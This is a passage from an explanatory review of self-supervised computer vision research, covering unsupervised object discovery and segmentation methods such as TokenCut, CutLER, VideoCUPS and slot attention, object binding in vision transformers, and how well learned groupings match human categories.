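Pairing across time improved the match in every comparison, most of all for the transformer with gaze crops. A narrow crop may contain only the cup, but the crop from the next glance can include the kettle. Although the transformer's representations came to reflect which objects are found together, Schaumlöffel and colleagues report that pairing across time did not improve its recognition of categories.

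Their test of eye movements supports the same distinction. The models got better at recognising categories, fine distinctions and individual objects when both frames of a pair had to come from a period of nearly still gaze. Removing the fastest gaze shifts probably removed many of the pairs that showed two different things. For recognising objects, pairs from a longer look at one thing were more useful than pairs that spanned a shift from one thing to another.

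A network can learn relations between objects more directly if the training objective targets them. In *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room* (2022), Liu, Sarker and colleagues hid an object in a scene and asked people and models to infer it from the surroundings. People first watched short clips of simulated homes in which unfamiliar shapes replaced household objects. Those who didn't learn the shapes' names still did better than chance, and those who did were only slightly more accurate. SimCLR and DINO also beat chance, but SeCo, a model trained to predict a hidden region's representation from its surroundings, did better than both. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because every model started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and was trained further for the task.

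### What each explanation accounts for

The loss treats invariance and co-occurrence the same way. It makes representations less sensitive to whatever varies within positive pairs, whether that is the angle of a dog's head or the difference between a fork and a slice of pie.

Invariance explains how backbones learn to recognise objects better than co-occurrence does. Roughly 85% of ImageNet crop pairs appear to show the same class, and accuracy fell when Aubret and colleagues mixed in too many other classes. In video, keeping the gaze on one object improved recognition. Co-occurrence within an object is still part of this process, because a network has to learn that a trunk and a tusk go together before it can treat them as views of the same animal.

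Co-occurrence between different objects better explains why forks end up near plates in the model's representations, especially in the projection head. It may also help the backbone learn categories from ordinary photographs, but this is still uncertain. One way to find out, which none of these studies tried, would be to train the same model twice, once with random crops and once with both crops confined to the same object, and compare the backbones.

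## Can a model find the objects in a scene without labelled examples?

Keeping both crops within one object would require masks, which take people a long time to draw. Researchers have three main ways of getting masks from unlabelled data. They can divide a picture into groups of similar patches, train a new network on the masks this produces, or build a network in which a few vectors compete to represent different parts of the picture.

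The difficulty depends on what the model must output. Object discovery requires only a box or mask around one object, with no name. Instance segmentation requires a separate mask for every object, so two dogs need two masks. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to a class, and both dogs can share one region. Panoptic segmentation combines the two by giving each countable object, such as a dog or car, both a class and its own mask. Researchers call these objects "things", and they call sand, sky and road "stuff", which gets only a class.

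### Cutting a graph of patches

The DINOv3 object-discovery score given earlier came from an algorithm called TokenCut, which works on one picture at a time. Its designers, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, treat the picture's patches as nodes in a graph and link them according to the cosine similarity of their vectors. TokenCut divides the graph into two sides, A and B, with a low normalised cut, a cost that Jianbo Shi and Jitendra Malik had developed for older kinds of image segmentation:

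Ncut(A, B) = C(A, B)/C(A, V) + C(A, B)/C(B, V)

C(A, B) is the total strength of the links between the two sides, and V is the set of all patches. So C(A, V) is the total strength of the links from patches in A to all patches, including those in A.

Suppose a picture has two patches of dog and two of sand, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 across pairs. Each patch's links to the other three add up to 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1. Separating dog from sand cuts four links of 0.1 each, and the patches on each side have links totalling 2.2, so this split scores 0.4/2.2 + 0.4/2.2 = 0.36, where lower is better. Isolating one dog patch cuts all its links and scores 1.1/1.1 + 1.1/3.3 = 1.33.

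Dividing by each side's total matters more in larger pictures. With 50 patches of dog and 50 of sand, separating the two cuts 2,500 weak links with a total weight of 250, while isolating a single patch cuts links with a total weight of only 49.1. An algorithm that minimised only the weight cut would therefore isolate one patch. The normalised value is 0.20 for the correct division and 1.01 for the single patch, so minimising it favours the correct division.

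A picture 480 pixels wide and high has 900 patches, far too many for an algorithm to try every division. TokenCut instead gives each patch a continuous value y and solves

(D − E) y = λ D y

where E is the matrix of links and D lists each patch's total link strength on its diagonal. The smallest eigenvalue, 0, belongs to the useless pattern in which every patch has the same value. The next one gives the best approximate cut. In the four-patch example, its pattern is 1, 1, −1, −1 and its eigenvalue is 0.36, the same as the cost of the cut. This is the algebra that separated table from sea, applied to patches within one picture instead of crops from many.

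TokenCut first simplifies the graph by setting each link to 1 if the similarity is at least 0.2 and to 0.00001 otherwise. After solving the equation, it splits the patches at their average value and treats the side containing the most extreme value as the object. This choice assumes that an object's patches have fewer strong links to the rest of the picture than background patches do. If the object side has several separate regions, TokenCut keeps one and draws a box around it.

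With a small DINO backbone, TokenCut scored a CorLoc of 68.8% on VOC 2007 and 58.8% on about 20,000 COCO images. The previous best method, LOST, scored 61.9% and 50.7% with the same backbone. A simpler method using the attention of DINO's class token scored 45.8% and 42.1%, so much of the result comes from how the patches are grouped.

In the later tests, which used each model's output vectors, DINOv3 scored 66.1% on VOC 2007, the small DINO model 61.1% and DINOv2 only 55.6%. DINOv2's score was low partly because its patch vectors contain artefacts. Wang and colleagues had instead used the "keys", vectors from inside DINO's last attention layer, which suit this task. Their 2022 score is still higher than DINOv3's, although the two procedures differ. A larger model and more data have evidently improved this kind of object discovery less than they have improved segmentation with a trained linear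 layer.

TokenCut also finds only one object per picture, which is all that CorLoc requires. In *PANC*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) point out that it can pick the wrong object when a scene contains several and that its cuts become unstable on nearly uniform textures. To address this, they add patches from annotated example pictures to the graph, which steers the cut towards the kind of object the user wants. This takes between 5 and 30 hand-drawn masks, depending on the type of image.

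### Training a segmenter on automatic masks

CutLER, which Xudong Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the cut repeatedly to get several masks from each picture. According to *S2D* (2025), it then trains a detection network on these masks and repeats the training for several rounds, using the network's own predictions as new pseudo-labels (training labels produced by a model or algorithm).

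A network can outperform the pseudo-labels it learns from, because their mistakes vary from picture to picture. If the cut finds most dogs and misses a few, the missed dogs still look like the others, so the network can learn to find them too. Ordinary training would penalise the network for marking a dog that has no pseudo-label, so CutLER's loss ignores predictions that don't overlap any pseudo-label.

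UnSAM, a later method, starts from CutLER's masks and merges the patches inside them step by step to produce nested masks for parts and wholes. *Diffuse2Seg* (2026) gets its pseudo-labels from diffusion models instead, and reports coming within 2.7 percentage points of SAM, Meta's Segment Anything Model, on a test that combines things and stuff. SAM learned from masks that people helped to make, so this is a small gap for a method trained without them. But these tests concern where the masks are, and a model can do well on them without classifying the masks.

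CutLER takes its first masks from ImageNet, where most pictures show one prominent object. A street scene has dozens of cars, people and signs, many of them small or half hidden, and splitting the picture along its most obvious boundary may only separate the road from the buildings.

### Grouping what moves together

The door, wheel and windscreen of a moving car cross the background together, which is a cue, missing from a photograph, that they belong to one object. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this cue in *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion*, inspired by research on how infants learn about objects by watching them move. They estimate how each pixel moves between video frames (optical flow) and cluster the pixels into masks. They then train an image network on these masks with contrastive learning. The 2026 version of the paper trains the network on pairs of pixels, so that it learns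 from moving objects which pixels belong together in a still picture.

This is still learning from co-occurrence, but here the model learns from regions that move together. Motion also separates individuals of the same class, since two identical cars driving at different speeds have similar textures but move differently. Liang and colleagues say their method focuses on the individual object, while other methods focus on its class. They report better results than earlier supervised and self-supervised models on estimating depth, detecting objects in three dimensions and predicting which parts of a space are occupied. These tasks require knowing where objects are, but they don't directly measure the quality of the masks.

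Motion doesn't separate every object either. A parked car has no motion of its own, and two people walking arm in arm may move as one. *Scene-Centric Unsupervised Video Panoptic Segmentation* (Reich, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) presents VideoCUPS, which uses motion to make pseudo-labels and then relies on training to extend them to objects that stand still. VideoCUPS needs only one camera, while CUPS, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, needed two side by side to measure depth.

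Reich and colleagues' VideoCUPS defines an object as anything that can move. It uses self-supervised networks to estimate each pixel's depth, its motion between frames (optical flow) and the probability that it belongs to something moving independently of the camera. Starting from pixels where this probability exceeds 0.15, the algorithm merges pixels up to eight apart if their depths differ by less than 2% and their motions by less than 4%. Because only nearby pixels have to match this closely, a walking person can form one mask even though the legs and head move differently.

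The algorithm then shifts each mask along the optical flow to compare it with the masks in the next frame. If two masks have an intersection over union above 0.4, they get the same object number. Separately, the algorithm groups DINO's patch features into 27 clusters, which serve as provisional classes. Each object gets the cluster that covers most of its pixels over the whole clip. Clusters that lie mainly inside the moving masks count as "things", and the others count as "stuff".

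The pseudo-labels cover only things that moved. As in CutLER, the training loss ignores predicted objects that don't overlap enough with a pseudo-label, so the network isn't penalized for detecting a parked car. Reich and colleagues also cut out objects the network detects with confidence and paste them into other clips at different sizes, which provides more examples of small objects.

The evaluation metric, STQ, is the geometric mean of the classes' mIoU and a score for how consistent the model keeps each object's mask and number over time. On Cityscapes-VPS, a collection of driving videos, the trained network scores well above the pseudo-labels it learned from. The pseudo-labels score 12.1, while a network trained on them in the ordinary way scores 17.8. Ignoring unmatched predictions raises this to 21.5, and the full method reaches 22.2.

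### From clusters to class names

As in other clustering tests, researchers need human labels to decide which cluster corresponds to "road" before they can score the results. For VideoCUPS, they count the pixels each cluster shares with each human-labelled class across the whole validation set. They then use Hungarian matching, a standard method, to pair clusters with classes so that the total overlap is as large as possible.

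Suppose cluster 7 covers 70 pixels of road and 60 of pavement, while cluster 12 covers 50 of road and 10 of pavement. Matching the largest overlap first would pair cluster 7 with road and leave cluster 12 with pavement, for a total of 70 + 10 = 80 pixels. Hungarian matching maximises the total, so it pairs cluster 7 with pavement and cluster 12 with road, for 60 + 50 = 110.

VideoCUPS's protocol matches thing clusters only with thing classes and stuff clusters only with stuff classes. When there are more clusters than classes, it assigns each remaining cluster to the class it overlaps most. The labels used for matching don't change the model's masks or clusters, but they come from the same videos used to score it. The matched score therefore measures how well the clusters could fit the human classes once somebody has named each cluster.

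The table gives STQ scores after this matching. U2Seg combines CutLER's masks with clusters of image features. Because U2Seg and CUPS process still images, Reich and colleagues added a separate tracker to both. For comparison, they also trained a network like VideoCUPS's with human labels from Cityscapes.

| Test videos | U2Seg | CUPS | VideoCUPS | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes-VPS | 11.4 | 20.6 | 22.2 | 42.0 |
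| KITTI-STEP | 24.0 | 34.2 | 37.3 | 53.9 |
| Waymo | 10.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| MOTS | 14.9 | 16.7 | 18.6 | 20.5 |

On Cityscapes-VPS, VideoCUPS scores about half as well as the supervised model, with a class mIoU of 32.3 against 65.3 and a tracking score of 15.3 against 27.0. The gap is much smaller on Waymo and MOTS, mainly because the supervised model does poorly outside the Cityscapes videos it learned from. MOTS shows people indoors and outdoors and is quite unlike Cityscapes. VideoCUPS also trained on Cityscapes but apparently depends less on that collection, though the matching step may also raise its scores a little.

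The gap is larger for finding and naming objects in photographs. *Reference-based Category Discovery* (2026) reports a COCO average precision of 7.3 for U2Seg and 5.9 for CutLER with clusters added. The paper's own method scored 10.6, but that method also receives a reference example of the object to find. The supervised detector built on DINOv3, described earlier, scored 66.1, but it is a far larger system, so human labels explain only part of the difference.

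### How far a few labels go

Reich and colleagues also used VideoCUPS as a starting point for training with human labels. The Cityscapes-VPS training set has 400 clips with 2,400 labelled frames. After training on a tenth of these labels, VideoCUPS matched a network that started from random weights and trained on all of them.

Random weights are a weak baseline, however, because DINO backbones are freely available and also need no labels. With a tenth of the labels, a network of the same design that started from DINO's weights scored 4.6 points lower than VideoCUPS, and with all the labels it scored 3.5 points lower. These margins are a better measure of how much the automatic masks add.

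With all 2,400 labels, VideoCUPS scored 38.1. The supervised comparison model scored 40.4 in this experiment and 42.0 in the main results, but it had also trained on 2,975 labelled still images. The automatic masks therefore provided most of the benefit of those images. Reich and colleagues still conclude that fully unsupervised methods cannot match a human system of classes.

### Slots that compete for patches

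In the methods described so far, the network produces patch vectors and a separate algorithm groups them. Slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes grouping part of the network. It starts with a few vectors called slots, often 5 to 10, and repeatedly adjusts them until each represents a different part of the picture.

For each patch i and slot k, the network computes a score s from the patch's vector and the slot's. It turns the scores into shares:

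a(i, k) = e^s(i, k) / Σ e^s(i, j)

The sum runs over all the slots j, so each patch's shares add up to 1. If one slot's share of a patch rises, the others' combined share falls, which researchers call competition. Each slot then moves towards the average of the patches, weighted by its share of each.

In a one-dimensional example that leaves out the learned parts of this update, four patches (an ear, a tail, some sand and a wave) have the values 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. Two slots start at 0.5 and −0.1, and the score is 5 times the product of patch and slot. The first slot gets 95% of the ear and 92% of the tail, but only 8% of the sand and 5% of the wave. After averaging, the slots are at 0.79 and −0.79. Another round moves them to 0.90 and −0.90, the averages of the dog patches and the beach patches, so the slight initial difference between the slots has led them to separate the dog from the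 beach.

Whether the slots come to represent objects depends on the training task, since these steps alone don't ensure it. In that task, a decoder has to rebuild the whole picture from the slots. Each slot holds a limited amount of information, and the usual explanation is that the network needs less of it if it stores together things that predict one another. An ear and a muzzle occur together, so one vector can describe both compactly.

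This worked well on artificial scenes of plain coloured shapes. Photographs were harder, because training a model to rebuild pixels favours slots that capture regions of similar colour and texture. In 2022, Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues introduced DINOSAUR, a model that rebuilds DINO's patch vectors instead of pixels. DINO can give similar vectors to a black patch and a white patch of the same dog. Later researchers applied slots to video and used diffusion models as decoders.

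The designer usually fixes the number of slots. With seven slots, a model can't represent 20 people in a crowd separately, and it may split a single large dog into head, body and legs. Slot attention is also an extra module on top of the transformer. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that this makes it harder to scale and train.

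### Do ordinary vision transformers already bind patches into objects?

Li and colleagues, from Konrad Körding's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania and collaborating groups, asked whether ordinary vision transformers can group features into objects without slots. Psychologists call this grouping binding. If a transformer does something similar, its patch vectors should indicate whether two patches belong to the same object.

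The researchers trained a probe on pairs of patch vectors from each frozen transformer, using ADE20k pictures in which people have outlined the objects. For patch vectors x and y, the probe's estimate that they belong to one object is

σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

Here W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices that reduce each vector to a few dimensions, and σ turns the result into a probability. The probe compares the two patches directly, and it did better than one that first assigned each patch to a class such as "car" and then compared the classes. The vectors therefore hold information about individual objects as well as classes.

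Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" is correct 72.6% of the time. The table shows the best layer of each model.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Gain over always answering "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | Self-distillation | 90.2% | 17.6 points |
| DINOv2, small | Self-distillation | 86.7% | 14.1 points |
| Vision transformer, large | ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 11.6 points |
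| CLIP, large | Image captions | 82.9% | 10.3 points |
| Masked autoencoder, large | Hidden pixels | 76.3% | 3.7 points |

DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder are both self-supervised, but they are at opposite ends of the table, with the supervised transformer between them. Binding therefore depends more on the training task than on whether training uses labels. Li and colleagues suggest that DINO learns binding because different crops of a picture often contain the same objects. A masked autoencoder may be able to fill in many hidden pixels from nearby colours and textures without identifying which object they belong to.

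To test whether DINOv2 uses the information about which patches belong together, the researchers took the part of each patch's vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of the same picture. Instance segmentation fell from 35.1 to 28.2 mIoU, and DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675, so the information seems to help with the task that DINO trains on. This assumes that the probe separates the information from a patch's other features. If it doesn't, the shuffling may have damaged those features too.

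The probe was trained on outlines drawn by humans, so its accuracy doesn't show that the patches form groups without labels. A label-free algorithm such as TokenCut, which groups patches by their similarity, may miss a distinction that a trained probe can find.

### Touching objects, large objects and parts

Li and colleagues also tested DINOv2 on a composite picture of two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. Up to the middle layers, the model increasingly distinguished each car from the others. In later layers, it began to treat all the red cars as one object. The final layers, which most methods use, are therefore poorly suited to separating similar objects.

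There is little direct evidence on touching objects, but Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured related problems in DINOv2 and DINOv3. A probe was 12 to 13 points less likely to separate patches from two different objects when the objects belonged to the same class. The gap remained when distance or object size was held constant. With plain cosine similarity the gap was only 5 to 6 points, so similar appearance explains only part of the effect. Among small objects in COCO, the gap was nearly 28 points. This suggests that a model is more likely to merge two touching terriers than a terrier and a cat.

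Large objects have the opposite problem and tend to come apart. The probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects that covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% in those covering 64 or more. Distance was the main reason. In large objects, DINOv3's estimated probability that two patches belonged together fell from 0.74 for patches less than 3 apart to 0.50 for those 22 to 32 apart. Singal fitted the decline with

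P(same | d) = a · e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level it approaches at long range. On COCO, λ was about 5.5 and c about 0.43. The decline by itself is unsurprising, because nearby patches usually look alike. The more useful result is that the long-range level seems to reflect class. Far-apart patches of one bus stay linked partly because they both look like bus, which would link them to a second bus as well.

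Singal wrote the preprint alone, and its estimates of λ vary with the probe. The overall pattern appeared with three types of probe and on both ADE20k and COCO, but that doesn't show whether the architecture, the training or the data caused it.

It is often unclear whether a part should count as a separate object. The probe linked a handle to its mug about as readily as it linked two patches of the mug. That matches annotations that treat the mug as one object, but a robot that has to grasp the handle needs a separate mask for it. Bicycles with riders, jackets with buttons and bunches of grapes can also be divided in several reasonable ways. If the test accepts only one of them, a model can lose points for a sensible answer.

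People face the same ambiguity even when they are given an object's name. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mirror, which may or may not include its frame. They collected test annotations from three experts and allowed several valid interpretations when scoring the model. UnSAM addresses the problem with nested masks that keep both parts and wholes, but the user still has to choose between them.

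### Trees in a forest

The assumption that objects stand out from their surroundings fails in forests. Tree trunks are thin, look alike, partly hide each other and don't move independently. The most obvious division of the picture is between the canopy and the ground.

Deoli and Berns (2026), in *ProGuT*, tested several unsupervised methods on CanaTree100, a set of 100 forest pictures with outlined trees. They used AP50, a version of average precision that counts a mask as correct if its intersection over union with a true mask is at least 0.5. Out of 100, CutLER scored 0.82 and MaskCut, TokenCut's multi-object successor, scored 0, while a supervised model scored 69.36. The unsupervised methods returned large blobs of background instead of trunks, and Deoli and Berns argue that more rounds of training on such masks could not fix this.

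Broad regions were easier to identify. On Freiburg Forest, STEGO, which groups DINO's patch features into classes, scored 57.6 mIoU across sky, trail, grass and other vegetation. An older method, PiCIE, scored 45.3, while supervised models ranged from 71.4 to 90.2. STEGO scored 73.5 on sky but only 31.2 on the trail, which a robot would need to recognise to know where to drive. The best supervised model scored 88.9 on the trail.

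Deoli and Berns's own method adds a rule about what trunks look like. A trunk has long, nearly vertical edges, so the method keeps only pixels where such edges appear at four scales, from about 8 to 64 pixels. It uses these pixels as starting points for SAM 2, a later version of SAM, which draws the masks. This raised AP50 on CanaTree100 to 34.2. However, a person supplied the rule, SAM 2 had learned from human annotation, and the method's image features came from CLIP, which learned from captions.

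The rule also fails in some forests. In FinnWoodlands, where snow covers parts of the trees, the final model matched only 12 of 712 trunks at the usual threshold. Many of the other predictions were in the right place but covered too little of the trunk's height.

### What SAM 3 gets from human annotation

SAM 3 takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a separate mask for every matching object in a picture or video. Unsupervised methods can't respond to a phrase because nothing connects their clusters to words. On LVIS, an image dataset with many rare classes, SAM 3 reached a mask average precision of 48.8 without training on the dataset's labels, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system.

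People provided much of the information behind this result. Carion and colleagues had AI models propose phrases and masks. In the first phase, human annotators checked whether each mask was good and whether any matching object was missing, then corrected the failures by hand. The researchers then trained language models on these decisions to do the same checks, which roughly doubled annotation speed and left the hardest cases to people.

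The resulting high-quality collection has 5.2 million images, 4 million different phrases and 52 million masks. Models trained on the human decisions produced and checked a second collection of 1.4 billion masks, with no people directly involved. Even SAM 3's backbone is a version of the Perception Encoder, which was trained on captions.

SAM 3, CutLER and VideoCUPS all train on masks that models produced, but SAM 3 also uses human annotators to correct mistakes. If CutLER's cuts repeatedly merge two touching dogs, its network can learn to do the same, and further rounds of training may reinforce the error. A SAM 3 annotator can reject the merged mask and draw a separate one for each dog.

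Researchers also use masks to improve self-supervised training, which returns to the earlier idea of confining both crops to one object. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (Geusen and Konukoglu, 2026) extends LeJEPA, which pushes vectors towards a Gaussian cloud, from whole pictures to individual objects. The network matches each object's representations across views. It also learns to separate the object from its surroundings and from other objects of the same class. To help it do this, the researchers paste copies of the object into other scenes.

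The method outperformed ordinary LeJEPA on ImageNet classification and on tracking objects in video, and it kept its lead when both were trained on as few as 256 pictures. This suggests that a model learns more per picture from matching the same object than from matching random crops, although the pasted copies and the extra loss may account for some of the improvement. The reported COCO experiments used the dataset's human-drawn masks. Masks can also come from an existing segmentation model, but models such as SAM themselves depend on human annotation.

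## How closely do the learned groups match human categories?

A mask shows where an object is, but not what kind of object it is. Researchers can compare a model's groups with human categories by clustering its vectors and matching the clusters to class names. They can also skip the clustering and test whether people consider things with nearby vectors similar.

### What a clustering score can hide

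Suppose a model sorts 50 photographs of cats and 50 of dogs into two clusters, which turn out to be indoor and outdoor photographs.

| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor cluster | 30 | 20 |
| Outdoor cluster | 20 | 30 |

Hungarian matching assigns each cluster a different class so that as many photographs as possible are labeled correctly. Here it labels the indoor cluster "cat" and the outdoor cluster "dog", which is right for 30 photographs in each cluster, or 60 of the 100, so the accuracy is 60%. The adjusted Rand index is 0.03, barely above chance. Yet the clusters separate indoor from outdoor photographs perfectly, and they would score 100% if the test labels were "indoor" and "outdoor".

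Now suppose the model forms four clusters: indoor cats, outdoor cats, indoor dogs and outdoor dogs. No cluster mixes the two animals, but one-to-one matching can use only one cluster for each class. The best match uses the 30 indoor cats and the 30 outdoor dogs, so the accuracy is again 60%. It would be 100% if several clusters could share a class. The same score can come from a model that ignored species and from one that separated the species perfectly but subdivided each. Setting the number of clusters equal to the number of classes rules out the second case, but it gives the algorithm information about the human categories.

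### Clustering ImageNet

Baydar and Akbas (2025) report 70.4% clustering accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes in *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*. They compare this with earlier methods, including SCAN at 39.9% and TEMI at up to 61.6%.

The ICCE method starts with frozen vectors from DINOv2. For each photograph, it lists as neighbours all others whose vectors lie within a fixed distance. It then trains 50 small classifiers, each with 1,000 outputs, to give a photograph and a randomly chosen neighbour the same output. The main term of the loss builds on pointwise mutual information, the measure behind word2vec. The classifiers number their clusters differently, so one classifier's cluster 1 may be another's cluster 5. ICCE therefore looks for a single grouping that shares as much information as possible with all 50, and trains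 a final classifier on the result.

The choice of neighbours mattered most. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using every photograph within the distance limit instead of a fixed 50 neighbours raised the average number of neighbours to about 941 and the accuracy from 81.9% to 91.0%. Combining the classifiers added almost nothing on the full ImageNet, where single classifiers averaged 70.2%. Most of the result therefore comes from DINOv2's own distances, which is good evidence that groups resembling human classes form without labels.

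ICCE is given the number of classes, as are most methods in this field. Like DINOv3's training, it favours groups of similar size, which suits ImageNet because its classes have nearly equal numbers of training images. In an unsorted photo archive, the number of classes is unknown and their sizes are uneven, so ICCE would probably score below 70.4% there.

Baydar and Akbas tested how much of the remaining error comes from wrong neighbours by rerunning the first stage with neighbour lists that contained only photographs of the same class. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.5% to 81.2%, so wrong neighbours account for about 10 points of the shortfall. The other 19 points must come from the clustering procedure or from classes that DINOv2's vectors don't separate cleanly.

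In category discovery, a related task, the learner gets labels for some classes and has to sort unlabelled pictures that may belong to those classes or to new ones. Some methods receive the total number of classes, while others estimate it. In both cases, the labelled classes indicate how finely people want the pictures divided. A learner that has seen labelled spaniels and terriers can infer that the new groups should also be breeds. Success therefore shows that a model can extend a human system of categories, which is easier than arriving at one without any labels.

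### The same pictures with 100 classes and with 20

CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes. CIFAR-20 contains the same photographs, but its designers merged the classes into 20 larger ones. ICCE scored 88.1% on CIFAR-100 and 74.2% on CIFAR-20, even though having fewer classes should make the task easier, since random guessing scores 5% instead of 1%.

Some of the larger classes have little visual unity. One contains clouds, forests, mountains and seas, and Baydar and Akbas point out that neighbour lists miss many of the connections within it. Other classes are arbitrary. The designers put buses in "vehicles 1" and streetcars in "vehicles 2", a division that a model could not learn from any amount of unlabelled data.

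When Baydar and Akbas supplied neighbour lists based on the 20 classes, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 97.1%. The network could easily represent the larger classes with these lists, but without them it lacked the information about which pictures people group together.

### Broad categories are often missing

Clustering puts each picture in only one group, so it can't show whether a model places dogs nearer to fish than to teapots. The odd-one-out test can, and Muttenthaler and colleagues used it in their Levels dataset to test vision models at three levels of detail. The table gives the share of triplets on which a model's choice matched the majority's choice, before and after the researchers retrained the model on human similarity judgments.

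| Triplets | Original models | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Three things from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two things from one class, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The original models did best at the boundaries between classes, where supervised classifiers matched or exceeded the level of agreement among people. They did worse on broad distinctions, where the label-trained classifier described earlier scored lowest and DINOv2, which trained without labels, scored highest. The two models also learned from different pictures, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result counts against the idea that self-supervised models miss broad categories because they train without class names.

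The retrained models could exceed the human score because the target was the majority's choice. Individual people often disagree with the majority, and a model that has learned the typical answer may disagree less often.

The retraining had three steps. Muttenthaler and colleagues took a large vision model and changed each of its vectors x into

x′ = Wx + b

choosing the matrix W and the vector b to match the human choices from THINGS, as well as how uncertain people were about each triplet. The changed model reached 61.7% on held-out triplets, against an estimated ceiling of 66.7%. They then used it as a teacher. It sorted ImageNet's pictures into 500 clusters, and the researchers drew ten million triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. Finally, they trained other models to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for which two pictures in each triplet were most alike.

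In the first step, W and b can only stretch, mix and shift what the teacher's original vectors already contain. Those vectors must therefore have held much of the information about broad categories, but the distances between them gave it too little weight. The same seems to be true of other models. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that linear transformations learned from one set of human judgments also improved the match with two other sets. They also found that model size and architecture had essentially no effect on the match, while the training data and objective had a much larger effect.

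The new distances also helped with tasks other than matching human judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four models on ten image collections, giving them one labelled example of each class, and retraining improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases. It also improved recognition when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures. One picture of a lizard is a better guide to the category "animal" if the model represents lizards as close to other animals rather than to green plants.

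However, people's judgments differ across cultures and contain contradictions, as the researchers acknowledge. The test also presents each triplet without a stated purpose for grouping the items. A biologist would group a whale with a cow, but someone planning a boat trip might group the whale with a shark.

### People sort by meaning, networks more by appearance

A model can make the same choice as a person for a different reason. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Florian Mahner and colleagues looked for the properties behind both sets of choices. They started from the THINGS judgments and simulated 20 million choices with VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet labels, using 24,102 photographs of the same objects.

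They then fitted a short list of numbers to each object, one per dimension, so that the lists would predict the choices. The numbers could not be negative, and the fitting pushed most of them towards zero, which makes each dimension easier to interpret as a property that an object has or lacks. The fitting produced 68 dimensions for people's choices and 70 for the network's. Two experts looked at the pictures with the highest values on each dimension and classified that dimension as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear.

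People's dimensions were mainly semantic, while a much larger share of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed. The two experts agreed on about 82% of these ratings. To check the ratings, the researchers tried to predict each dimension from word vectors trained only on text, which should work better for semantic dimensions than for visual ones, and found a similar pattern.

The network's similarities between objects correlated at 0.55 with people's, so the agreement was partial, and some of the network's groupings were odd. On the dimension that best matched "animal", people's values were consistently high for animals, while the network's were low for some animals and high for some non-animals, including cages and mesh.

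VGG-16 learned from labels, so a lack of labels can't explain its reliance on appearance. Mahner and colleagues repeated the ratings for four other networks, including Barlow Twins, which is self-supervised, and CLIP, which learned from captions. All four had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions than people did, though CLIP's share was smaller than VGG-16's.

Part of the difference may also come from the task. Someone who sees three photographs recognises the objects and can use what they know about them, including things that aren't in the pictures. Mahner and colleagues note that human vision might rely more on appearance in the earlier stages of recognising an object, which similarity judgments would not reveal.

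Networks with different designs learn some of the same meaningful dimensions. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions from varied networks and found some that recurred across architectures and training tasks, including ones that reflect the meaning of a picture. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 models and found that the shared dimensions captured high-level properties of objects. Models with more of these dimensions better predicted activity in the object-responsive part of the macaque brain, with a correlation of 0.74. One plausible explanation is that brains and networks pick up the same regularities because they are exposed to the same visual world. That would help explain why unlabelled training finds so many human categories, and why it finds some more readily than others.

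### Language models match categories but miss typicality

Human categories also have an internal structure. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch measured such differences in the 1970s by asking people to rate how typical each member of a category was.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, combined two of Rosch's datasets with one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, giving 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and clothing. They took vectors for these words from more than 40 language models with up to 72 billion parameters, and from word2vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector. They clustered the vectors with k-means, using as many clusters as there were human categories. They then compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted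 mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the input vectors, before context affects them, and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, at least as high as models 100 times its size. Word2vec and GloVe came close to the best scores of modern models, so simple co-occurrence in text is enough to recover a good part of everyday categories. In OLMo-7B, the score rose from almost zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

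Shani and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared the ranking with people's ratings of how typical each item is. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT's input vectors but below 0.15 for most models that predict the next word. The layers that separated the categories best usually matched the typicality ratings less well than the input vectors did.

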